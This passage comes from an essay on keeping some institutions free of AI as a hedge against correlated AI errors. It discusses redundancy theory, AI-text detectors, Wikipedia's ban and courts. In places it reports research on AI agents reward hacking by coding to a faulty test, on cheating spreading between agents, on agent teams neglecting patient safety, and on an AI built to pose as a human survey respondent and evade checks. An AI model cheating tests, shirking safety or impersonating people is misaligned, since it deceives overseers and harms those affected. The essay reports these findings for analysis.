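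Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They used the same specification, 23 models, five coding tools and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the acceptance tests. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Shape of Code counted the joint failures within each language and found 426 for Pascal, 424 for Python and 424 for Rust. Nearly the same inputs therefore caused joint failures in all three languages, so changing the language did little to make the failures independent.

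Voting still reduced failures. When Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote, and more than two thirds of the groups never failed. A partly dependent backup can still be worth having, especially when it is as cheap as an AI-written program. A human institution costs far more, so it needs to add something that a second AI cannot.

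### How often AI systems err together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may overlap more.

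Shared errors are a problem when one AI marks another's work. Kim and colleagues found that an AI judge overrates less accurate models, because it accepts a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one. They also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interview the top quarter of applicants. When every firm used a randomly chosen model to rank the applicants, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been unrelated, only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 percent, would have got none. Someone who appealed from one AI to another would similarly have a worse chance than if the AIs' judgments were unrelated.

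The same pattern appears in law and medicine. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 percent. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) reports that when three models answered medical questions together, many of their high-risk errors were unanimous. A hospital that called a doctor only when its AI systems disagreed would have missed those errors.

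Statisticians can convert this overlap into a number of independent votes. If n judges have an average error correlation of r, they are equivalent to about n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that Kohli (2026) applied this approach to nine leading AI judges from seven model families and found that they were equivalent to about two independent judges. This estimate can still be too high, because an average correlation between pairs can hide a small group of questions that every judge gets wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that all 15 models in a pool were wrong together on about 3 percent of questions, far more often than their average correlation predicted.

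AI systems can also become dependent through contact. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied reward hacking, which here means passing an automatic test by cheating. Vaid gave AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. An agent could honestly report the fault or submit a correct program that failed, or it could cheat by writing code to produce the wrong answer the test expected, which the instructions forbade.

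In the first experiment, 7 percent of agents working alone cheated. In teams, 94 percent cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4 percent of those who had seen only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but about a third of the agents who then saw a rejected cheat in the shared record still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

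Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the percentages may not apply to a tax office. Models also differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. But the experiments show that how a model behaves alone can be a bad guide to how it behaves in a group. Two AI checks that were nearly independent when an agency installed them could lose that independence once they began to read each other's work.

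The timing of a correction mattered too. When an honest agent warned its team about the faulty test and the cheat had no label, 20 percent of agents cheated. When the same warning came after the system had accepted the cheat, 82 percent cheated. An AI-free zone that publishes its findings once a year may publish them after the mistake has already spread through the system.

### Whether people are different enough

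These results favour a human check over a second AI if people's errors are less correlated with an AI's than a second AI's errors would be. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives some indirect evidence that they are. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of three AI models had an average correlation of 0.77, while studies of human forecasters typically find correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. By the formula above, the three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, and three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1.

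But people share errors too. The programs people wrote for Knight and Leveson's experiment failed together more often than chance would predict, and by a larger factor than the AI programs in the later experiment. When asked which parts of the problem were hardest, the programmers gave strikingly similar answers. Judges who went to the same few law schools, or doctors who follow one set of guidelines, may likewise miss the same things. If all twelve members of a jury trust a forged photograph, their agreement is no better evidence that it is genuine than one juror's opinion.

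People can also make the same errors as AI. Language models learn from human writing, including its misconceptions, and some problems are hard for anyone. Ron and colleagues traced many of the joint failures of AI-written programs to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, which would probably trouble human programmers too. People and AI would share more errors if reviewers took their views from AI outside work, or lost the skill to judge a case without it.

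How much a human check adds depends on what share of the AI's misses a person would catch, which comparisons of AI with AI, or of people with people, do not measure. Suppose that an AI system misses 10 percent of faults. A second AI has the same miss rate, and 60 percent of each AI's misses come from causes they share, while the rest are independent. Together they miss 0.06 + 0.04², or about 6.2 percent. A human reviewer misses 30 percent of all faults. If the reviewer's misses are independent of the first AI's, the two together miss only 3 percent. But if the AI's misses are mostly hard cases, and the reviewer overlooks 70 percent of those misses, the pair misses 7 percent, and the second AI would be the better choice.

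Better AI weakens the case for human checks on ordinary mistakes. Suppose that a million decisions include 10,000 faulty ones, and the AI misses one fault in a thousand, so ten get through. A human reviewer who checked all million decisions might catch seven of those ten, but with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would also object to about 49,500 sound decisions, so the review would not be worth paying for.

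The stronger reason for a human check is that the AI's error rate might differ from what people believe. An agency usually measures that rate against answers it already trusts, and if those answers come from other AI systems, the measured rate will miss any errors the systems share. People checking a small sample of cases can reveal such an error because it would affect many cases in the same direction. The human check would then work more like an audit than a safeguard on each decision.

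### How extra safeguards can lower safety

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many American experts wanted more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, gave three reasons why extra guards could make the sites less safe.

One reason is that a new safeguard can bring a hidden common cause of failure. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) illustrates this with aircraft engines. More engines make it less likely that all of them will stop, but more likely that one will catch fire and destroy the plane. Similarly, each new guard is another person who might help the attackers. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, by Matthew Bunn and Sagan, cites a database in which guards committed 41 percent of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. If an AI-free court had the power to suspend a benefits system, someone could stop everyone's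 benefits by bribing or threatening its judges.

People also tend to do less when they know that others share the task, which Sagan calls social shirking. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suggests that this helped cause the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. More than 100 people took part in its reviews, and none of them caught switches that engineers had apparently installed upside down. Sagan's last reason is overcompensation, where people take greater risks because they feel protected. A company might test an AI system less before release because it expects a human court to catch the system's mistakes.

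Whether these effects outweigh the benefit of another safeguard depends on how strong they are. In Sagan's example of shirking, one guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the guards otherwise act independently, two are 84 percent effective together, adding more lowers that figure, and six are useless. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that it is more plausible to multiply each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for every guard added. The force is then about 92 percent effective with four or five guards, and its effectiveness declines slowly as more are added. Bunn adds that a larger force can watch its own members better and may be more willing to fight. Neither Sagan nor Bunn had public data on how real guard forces behave.

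Ghaffarzadegan simulated Sagan's mechanisms on a computer. In the simulation, adding guards could reduce security because of insider threats, and shirking made the problem worse. Overcompensation did not reduce security by itself, but it left the system more vulnerable to failures with a common cause. The simulation tests the consistency of Sagan's reasoning, but it cannot show how large the effects are in practice.

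There is now some experimental evidence of shirking among AI systems. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to catch at least 95 percent of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 a patient, and no program could do both. In some runs a single agent did all the work, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight others running on the same model.

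With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's detection rate for sepsis cases was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With two older models, the difference was five points or less. In a similar task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest difference of the five models, at three points. More capable models therefore did not consistently make teams safer or less safe.

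In the sepsis task, teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, less likely to notice that it would harm patients, and less likely to fix it if they did notice. These three differences accounted for most of the gap. The evidence was weaker in the news task, where the same differences consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. Srinivasan and colleagues call this behaviour diffusion of responsibility, psychologists' term for what happens when bystanders each leave a problem to someone else. They tested only Anthropic's models, so other companies' models might behave differently.

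Peer review among the agents did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements for the whole program and make one agent responsible for meeting them, with authority to change any part of the program. A human reviewer inside an AI process could easily end up like one of the eight ordinary team members, competent and well-meaning but responsible only for the form in front of them.

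### When the fault looks for a way through

The calculations so far assume that faults are accidents, unrelated to how the checks work. An adversary, however, studies the checks first. Suppose a benefits agency has three offices, which miss 1, 1 and 16 percent of fraudulent claims. If fraudsters chose an office at random, 6 percent of their claims would succeed. If they knew which office was weakest, they would all apply there, and 16 percent would succeed. Improving the other two offices would not lower that rate.

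An adversary can also try repeatedly. If two independent checks together miss 1 percent of faults, someone who submits 100 different versions of a false claim has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). With 300 versions, the chance is 95 percent. If the adversary learns exactly which faults both checks miss, it can submit only those, and the checks will miss all of them instead of 1 percent.

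This can happen without anyone intending an attack. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* points out that measuring a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers cannot replace testing it on answers that an AI has optimised to please that judge. If a company trains its AI to write permit applications by rewarding it for every approval, the applications may end up exploiting the officials' blind spots. Gradual disempowerment could produce this kind of pressure because firms would keep whatever got past the human check and drop the rest.

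A slow human institution has one advantage here, because a judge who hears each claimant in person cannot consider 300 versions of the same story and will probably remember the previous one. But people, unlike software, can be bribed, threatened or flattered. Nuclear facilities partly deal with this through the two-person rule, under which nobody handles a weapon alone. Bunn notes that Russian weapons guards use a three-person rule. These rules don't help if all the insiders are working together.

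The people who run the checks may also have aims of their own. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) criticised earlier theories of redundancy for taking the behaviour of agencies as given. In its model, agencies choose how hard to work and may oppose the policy of whoever gave them the task. The staff of an AI-free zone might report too many faults if they dislike AI, or too few if their budget comes from the AI agency.

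Security planners therefore ask which attackers a system could defeat instead of giving it one overall failure rate. They write a description of the attackers' number and abilities, called the design basis threat, and then hire people to play them. Bunn favours these exercises because real attackers may think of something the designers did not, and because guards grow complacent when nothing happens. An AI-free court could be tested in a similar way by a team that tries to get forged evidence past it.

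### What makes a zone redundant

An AI-free zone meant only to keep institutions dependent on people does not have to satisfy redundancy theory. One that claims to make a system more reliable, either as a check or as a fallback, should meet these conditions:

1. The people in the zone can do the whole task without AI, as either of Bendor's circuits can stop the car. If the zone is a fallback, switching the AI off for a week would show how much of the work they can take over.
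2. They catch a useful share of the faults that the AI misses. A designer can measure this by mixing cases in which the AI is known to have been wrong into the ordinary workload. A hundred such cases would give the share to within about ten percentage points.
3. Reviewers record their answers before they see those of the AI or of one another. Their evidence comes, as far as possible, from sources that the AI did not use.
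4. One named person is responsible for whether the whole process works and may examine any part of it.
5. The rules state in advance what happens when the zone and the AI disagree, and which error is worse. The zone has enough staff to deal with the false alarms.
6. The AI's operators meet the same safety standards as they would if the zone did not exist.
7. Nobody outside the zone can predict which cases it will examine, and skilled outsiders regularly try to get something past it.

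The second condition works for common faults but not for very rare disasters. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence when failures have to be extremely rare. For example, an office that handled 100,000 cases a year would need about 30 years without a joint failure to be 95 percent confident that the rate was below one in a million. By then, both the AI and the staff would have changed many times.

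For such cases, designers have to rely on how they build the zone. *An engineering perspective on avoiding inadvertent nuclear war* credits physical separation and simple mechanical devices, which engineers can understand completely, with preventing accidental nuclear detonations. A locked room, a paper record and a witness who testifies in person have a similar advantage. They can all fail, but people can see most of the ways they might, and AI systems can fail in few of the same ways.

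## Deciding what counts as free of AI

A spell-checker, a search engine and a chatbot that drafts decisions may all use AI, so an institution that promises to work without AI has to specify which uses it forbids. The four levels of exclusion are a starting point. For each level, a designer has to work out what the rule bans, what the institution would lose by following it, how anyone would notice a breach, and how AI could still influence the institution.

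Suppose an office decides appeals about state benefits. Its 250 officials decide 100,000 appeals a year without AI, or 400 each. Every appeal begins with a written statement from the claimant and ends with a written decision.

### Level 1: a person signs every decision

Level 1 requires only that a person make each decision. AI can still prepare the files, which saves money because perhaps 100 officials could then do the work of 250. But breaches are hard to detect, because an official who approves whatever the AI recommends leaves the same signature as one who has thought about each case.

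Many laws rely on that signature. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills and other policy documents from around the world. Some restrict decisions a computer makes alone. Others stress that officials must remain free to overrule the computer, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

Green argues that none of these approaches protects people reliably. An agency can escape a ban on fully automatic decisions by adding an official who approves everything. Freedom to overrule the computer helps only if officials can tell when it is wrong, and most research suggests that they can't. Police in London believed that a facial recognition system's matches were correct about three times as often as they were. American judges frequently overruled an algorithm's advice to release defendants before trial, so more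 people stayed in jail. Explaining an algorithm's answer can also make people more likely to accept the answer when it is wrong.

Green argues that these rules also do harm, because they make a faulty algorithm look safe to adopt and shift the blame for its mistakes from the agency's leaders to junior staff. Green would still let agencies adopt algorithms, but only after publishing evidence that an algorithm suits the decision and that people can oversee it effectively, and only after public review and approval.

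Most of Green's evidence concerns risk scores and other tools that are older than today's chatbots. It also includes an exception, in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

Recent experiments with chatbots mostly support Green. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered difficult questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6 percent. In a later experiment, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28 to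 10 percent but raised average confidence from about 30 points to 76.

Financial incentives helped a little. In one experiment, participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, with a reminder before every question. With this incentive, those who had AI asked for its advice less often and got 16 percent right instead of 11. But they still declined to answer only 8 percent of the questions, compared with 41 percent among people with the same incentive and no AI. These experiments show that people who would otherwise have admitted ignorance often accept a wrong answer from AI. However, the questions were film trivia, which is very different from a benefits appeal, and the results cannot show how often AI gives bad advice at work.

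Experts can make the same mistake in their own field. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms. Twelve of the 40 cases came with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. The wrong suggestions reduced correct ratings from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. Bad advice from a person may be just as harmful. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, inaccurate advice lowered accuracy whether it was labeled as coming from a person or an AI. AI poses a particular danger because one system can give the same bad advice to every official in an institution.

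However, people do not always defer to AI. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public followed wrong AI advice in 9 percent of trials, and cadets at the US Military Academy did so in 3.9 percent. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output, and four that did not. The four that did not find it all gave experts tasks that fitted their work, while five of the nine that did used online workers with no stake in the answer.

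A designer can therefore reduce deference, though probably not eliminate it. Employing people who know the work helps, as does making it as easy to correct the AI as to accept its answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's errors when doing so took extra effort.

The appeals office could look for rubber-stamping by planting known errors, as in the test of a human backup, but it would have to withdraw any missed errors before they reached claimants. Counting how often officials overrule the AI is a poorer test, because they may overrule it when it is right. Even officials who catch every error can come to weigh factors as the AI does. Green cites simulated court decisions in which risk scores led judges, law students and laypeople to give risk more weight.

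### Level 2: nobody in the office uses AI

Level 2 bans all AI use by staff, so the office needs all 250 officials again. If they work in one building, on paper or on computers with no outside connection, supervisors can look for breaches by checking devices. If they work from home, the office has little evidence of breaches except the decisions they send in, and it will probably consider buying software that detects AI-written text.

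The best detectors are good at recognising text that AI wrote from beginning to end. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested five of them on peer reviews, the reports that experts write on scientific papers. They collected human-written reviews from 2017 or earlier, years before ChatGPT's release, and had language models polish them or write new ones. The two commercial detectors labelled the following shares as written by AI:

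| Who wrote the review | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 98.3% | 95.8% |
| A person, with AI polishing the language | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| A person alone | 0% | 1% |

The results for purely human reviews may overstate the detectors' accuracy, because the makers might have trained the detectors on the same reviews. Fast-DetectGPT, the best of the three open-source detectors, caught only 70 percent of the fully AI-written reviews. When the researchers used AI to paraphrase AI-written reviews to evade detection, Pangram still labelled 92.8 percent of them as AI or mixed.

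Detectors have more trouble with human writing that people have polished with AI. An office that let officials polish their own drafts with AI would wrongly flag about 3 percent of those drafts as AI-written. Saha and colleagues conclude that a rule allowing AI only for polishing is unenforceable. A complete ban avoids these errors because polishing would also break the rule, but detectors can mistake polished text for purely human writing.

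Error rates also vary with the kind of text. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) reports that a detector flagged between 0 and 2.2 percent of the medical articles from each month before generative AI became popular. Nearly all of those flags must have been wrong.

If the appeals office screened 100,000 decisions that people had written, a detector with a false-positive rate of 1 percent would wrongly flag about 1,000 of them. If the errors fell at random, an honest official who wrote 400 decisions a year would have a 98 percent chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰), so nearly all the staff would come under suspicion every year. If the detector instead reacted to certain writing styles, it would repeatedly flag the same few people.

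A detector's flag is also weaker evidence when most people obey the rule. Suppose that AI wrote 500 of 100,000 decisions, and that the detector caught 98 percent of those but also flagged 1 percent of the human-written ones. It would flag 490 AI-written decisions and 995 human-written ones, so two flags in three would be wrong. If AI had written 10,000 of the decisions, only about one flag in twelve would be wrong. An office with honest staff should therefore treat a flag as a reason to ask the official to explain the decision in person, not as proof that AI wrote it.

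### How Wikipedia enforces its ban

Wikipedia has had to enforce a rule against AI-written text without being able to restrict physical access, because anyone with an internet connection can edit it. In August 2025, editors of the English-language edition began letting administrators quickly delete some AI-generated articles. They feared that people could produce bogus articles faster than volunteers could remove them, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles*. In November, they adopted a guideline against using AI to write articles from scratch (quoted in Willison, 2025).

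That was too narrow to solve the problem. Reports about AI text continued to overwhelm editors, and on March 20, 2026, they accepted a broader ban, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Information Age's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles* gives the vote as 40 to 2. The German-language edition had already adopted its own ban in February with a majority of almost two thirds, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

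Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models states that "the use of LLMs to generate or rewrite article content is prohibited", with two exceptions. Editors may ask a language model to suggest refinements to their own writing, if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content. They may also use one to translate articles from another language's Wikipedia, under separate guidance. The ban therefore falls between levels 1 and 2. The German rule also lets editors use AI for research.

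The guideline warns that some people naturally write like a language model, so style alone does not justify punishing an editor. Volunteers instead look at the person's whole record. Under Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content, they can remove a series of edits without reviewing each one if the edits match the timing and pattern of others by the same person that were very likely AI-generated. They can do this only if the person has stopped editing, has admitted using AI and agreed to the clean-up, or is blocked for AI use, or if other editors have agreed to the removal in a public discussion. Any editor can restore the text, but must first check it closely against its sources and take responsibility for it.

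Under this procedure, anyone who wants to keep a suspect paragraph has to check it, whereas that work usually falls to whoever wants to remove it. Writing a false paragraph with AI takes seconds and checking it may take an hour, so volunteers could not keep up if they had to disprove every claim before removing it. The appeals office could likewise set aside a suspect decision unless another official reviewed the file and was willing to sign the decision.

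The best evidence on results comes from Wiki Education, a nonprofit that teaches students and others to write for Wikipedia. It ran 3,078 new articles from its programmes through Pangram, which flagged 178, none from before ChatGPT's release (Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*). About half the organisation's staff spent a month reviewing the flagged articles. In autumn 2025 it began emailing students automatically when Pangram flagged their work. According to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), the flagged share of student-written content peaked in the spring 2025 term and has since fallen to just above 10 percent.

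The fall began before the March 2026 ban, so the ban cannot explain all of it. Training and quick feedback probably contributed, but some students may also have learned to avoid detection. Wiki Education acknowledges that it has no good way to measure how much AI text Pangram misses. For Wikipedia more widely, *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (Huang et al., 2026) estimates that language models have affected about 1 percent of the text in certain categories of article.

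Wikipedia's approach protects accuracy better than independence. When Pangram flags a student's text, Wiki Education asks the student to confirm that the cited source supports each claim, and allows the text if it does. This is sensible for an encyclopedia, but checking citations would not reveal whether an AI chose which true claims to include and which to leave out. If an AI-free zone is to serve as an independent check, the people running it need to know how a text was produced as well as whether it is correct.

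### Level 3: the material coming in is free of AI

At level 2, the appeals office still reads claimants' statements that a chatbot may have written, and its officials still look things up online. Level 3 bans these inputs too.

The web is already a poor source of text for an institution meant to stay free of AI. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24 percent of the pages automated crawlers could reach in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. They analysed 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026 and corrected for errors made by AI-text detectors. The share was close to zero before 2022 and has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025.

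AI text is less common on government and university sites than on commercial ones, and less common on sites that many other important sites link to. In the most central group, which includes the Internet Archive and the European Union, 11.6 percent of pages contained AI text, compared with 27.5 percent on the least connected sites, which mostly belong to small businesses, local organisations and individuals. Officials who used only well-known sites would reduce their exposure by about half. Official sources may still contain AI text, which has also entered scientific papers and judges' chambers.

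A zone might also need surveys, for example to find out whether claimants think the office treats them fairly. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) tests an AI program built to take online surveys while posing as a person. The program adopts an age, income, education and home state, remembers its earlier answers, and types with plausible mistakes. It passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. One question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, and the program typed 17 every time.

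Rothschild, Barari and colleagues objected in *Reply to Westwood* (2026) that passing a single survey is much easier than keeping an account on a platform that checks members' identities and watches their behaviour over time. One of them works for such a platform, Prolific, and another used to advise it, but later evidence partly supports their objection.

In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person and to several AI agents, then kept the five that most reliably told the two apart. Only 2.4 percent of the people failed any of the five, so the researchers could use them on seven online platforms. On Prolific, 6 percent of respondents failed, not significantly more than in person. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, 41 percent failed. Some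 may have been people pasting in answers from elsewhere. In a pilot study described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45 percent of Prolific participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question.

Suspect answers changed the results. Mechanical Turk respondents rated the use of AI in surveys as more ethical than people tested in person did, with an average of 2.33 compared with 0.86. After Zhang and colleagues removed the respondents who had failed, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, and the difference between the two groups was no longer statistically significant.

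Agents that ran without human help on an improved version of Westwood's instructions failed the tests every time, except for one whose designer knew all the tests in advance. That agent was never caught, but it cost $6.23 per survey, far more than the $1 a participant earned, so nobody would use it to make money. Someone who wanted to change a survey's result might still find it cheap, because 100 false responses would cost about $620 if they could get past the platform's identity checks.

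These findings suggest that a level 3 zone should collect evidence in person where it can. If the appeals office replaced written statements with half-hour interviews, it would need 50,000 more hours a year, or about 30 more full-time officials. That is expensive, but the office would not accuse 1,000 honest claimants of using AI or turn away people who cannot write a good statement without help. Claimants could still rehearse with a chatbot, but the interviewer could ask questions they had not rehearsed.

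For background material, the office could rely on documents from before November 30, 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Wikipedia's removal guideline treats edits from before that date as very unlikely to be AI-generated. Old documents are useful for history and established law, but they cannot show whether someone is too ill to work this year.

### Level 4: the people are free of AI's influence

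Level 4 adds a ban on AI in the officials' education and in the news and advice they rely on. One reason for this ban is that AI can influence people who never choose to consult a chatbot, through search results or AI-written political messages. In their last experiment, Marcoccia and colleagues displayed the AI's answer automatically, as search engines now do with AI summaries, instead of waiting for people to ask. The share of questions that people declined to answer fell from 35 percent to 1 percent.

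The main drawback of level 4 is that it makes recruitment harder. The office would have to train people from an early stage, with human teachers and books, and many otherwise suitable candidates would not qualify. It could enforce the rule during training with handwritten and oral examinations, but it would have to trust trainees to follow the rule at home.

The office could instead look for the effects of AI on officials' judgment. It could give officials cases on which leading AI systems make a known mistake, and compare their answers with decisions that officials made on similar cases before 2022. If today's officials made the AI's mistake much more often, AI might have shaped their thinking. A change in the law or in training could have the same effect, so the result would justify an investigation but would not prove a breach.

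Some influence would remain even if everyone obeyed. Officials talk to colleagues, friends and claimants who use AI, and may pick up its phrases and assumptions. If reading so much machine-written text makes people write like machines, it will become harder to tell from a document's style whether its author used AI. Level 4 is therefore realistic only for a small group, such as a panel that decides a sample of appeals afresh.

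### Search, spelling, translation and disability

Most disputes about the boundary will concern ordinary tools. It helps to ask whether a tool determines the content or passes on what a person has expressed, and whether someone can check its output against an original without using AI.

**Search engines** choose content, because they determine what an official sees first. Turning off AI summaries removes AI's most direct influence, but the ranking may still depend on AI and the results may include AI-written pages. A level 2 office could allow ordinary search and ban the summaries. A level 3 office would need a library of sources selected by people, with an index they could use without AI.

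Spell-checkers that compare words with a dictionary add almost nothing to what the writer meant, so even a strict zone can allow them. Tools that rewrite sentences can add more. Saha and colleagues found that language models asked to polish a review sometimes added new content when they were not told to preserve the original. Light, Grammarly-style corrections did not cause the same rise in false accusations as other kinds of polishing. A workable rule would let software mark a possible error but leave the person to correct it.

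**Translation** is harder, because an official who doesn't know the original language can't see what the translation has changed. Human interpreters are the obvious choice, but refusing machine translation would shut out claimants whose language no available interpreter speaks. The office could allow machine translation for these claimants, record each exception, and keep the original. Once a human translator was available, they could check any passage that might decide the case.

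**Transcription** is easier to allow if the office keeps the recording. Anyone who doubts a sentence in the transcript can check it against the recording, and the recording should prevail if the two differ. An AI summary of a hearing should stay out of a level 2 zone, because someone would have to listen to the whole hearing to find out what the summary left out.

**Disabled people** may depend on AI to read, write or speak. A ban without exceptions would keep some of them from working in the zone or appealing to it, which would be unjust and probably illegal in many countries. Enforcement can also exclude them by accident. One of Zhang and colleagues' tests flagged people who pressed unusually few keys, which might include people who dictate.

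Dictation software and screen readers mostly pass on words that a person chose, so the zone's rules can allow them, preferably on a device with no outside connection. Software that describes a photograph to a blind official determines what that official learns about the evidence. A human assistant could describe the photograph instead, if the official agreed. Exceptions should name the function a tool performs, such as turning speech into text, and someone should check the approved tools after every software update, because an update may let a dictation program rewrite what its user said.

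## Courts

Courts are an obvious place to start keeping institutions free of AI, because judges can order other institutions to act or stop. A judge can release a prisoner, block a new regulation or make a ministry pay a pension, and officials in most democracies comply even if they disagree. Judges also have some discretion, because they apply general laws to particular people. If AI ran most ministries and companies, a courtroom might be one of the few places where a human could still soften or refuse a decision.

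Courts also have long experience of excluding improper influences on their decisions. Judges exclude evidence that the police obtained illegally, tell jurors not to look up the defendant online, and withdraw from cases in which they have a personal stake. They hear witnesses in person and give their reasons in public. Until about 2022, courts normally did much of what an AI-free court would have to do.

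### Whether the judge should be human

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), the law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue for human judges on the ground that, in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to judgment themselves. A judge who sends someone to prison lives under the same criminal law and could one day be a defendant, while an AI system could not. Because their concern is equality between citizens, the argument would hold even if AI made fewer mistakes.

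The argument fits juries better than it fits many judges, since a well-paid judge will probably never apply for a disability benefit or face eviction. A judge who signs whatever an AI recommends also meets its requirement in form, because that judge could still be put on trial. For the argument to have much force, the person who could change places with the defendant must also think the case through, and level 1 does not ensure that.

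Avery (2026), in *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, asks whether law made by AI could have the same authority as law made by people. The authority of law may depend on people having deliberated and given one another reasons, whereas surgery done successfully by a robot is still surgery. Avery leaves the question open but cites evidence that people see law as less authoritative when a machine wrote it. That reaction could fade as people get used to AI, so it may not protect human courts for long.

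In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, considers the usual grounds for such a right, including accuracy and the need for reasons, and concludes that they do not support a general one. People also make inaccurate decisions that they cannot explain well. Huq would instead give people a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, roughly one made by a system whose errors have been measured and kept within proper limits.

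Huq's argument is a strong one about what a court owes a person in a single case. The justification for a hedge is different: somebody has to check the machine's calibration against decisions that did not depend on AI. A society could accept Huq's conclusion for most cases and still need judges to decide some without AI.

The practical arguments against human judges are that they are slow, inconsistent and expensive. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, recorded how long it took to write a 130-page ruling and then had an AI tool draft findings of fact for the same case. He estimates that AI could have cut the wait for an answer from ten months to two, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025). That is one judge's estimate from one case, but even half the saving would matter to someone waiting for money to live on. Private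 arbitration by AI may soon make human courts look even more expensive.

The best-known evidence of inconsistency is a study of parole hearings by Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, which *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites along with other research on irrelevant influences. The share of favourable rulings fell steadily during each session and recovered after the judges ate. Critics later pointed out that the order of the cases was not random, because prisoners without lawyers tended to come last in a session, so the effect of hunger is probably smaller than it appeared. Still, few people doubt that two judges can treat the same case differently.

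### Experiments that compare AI with judges

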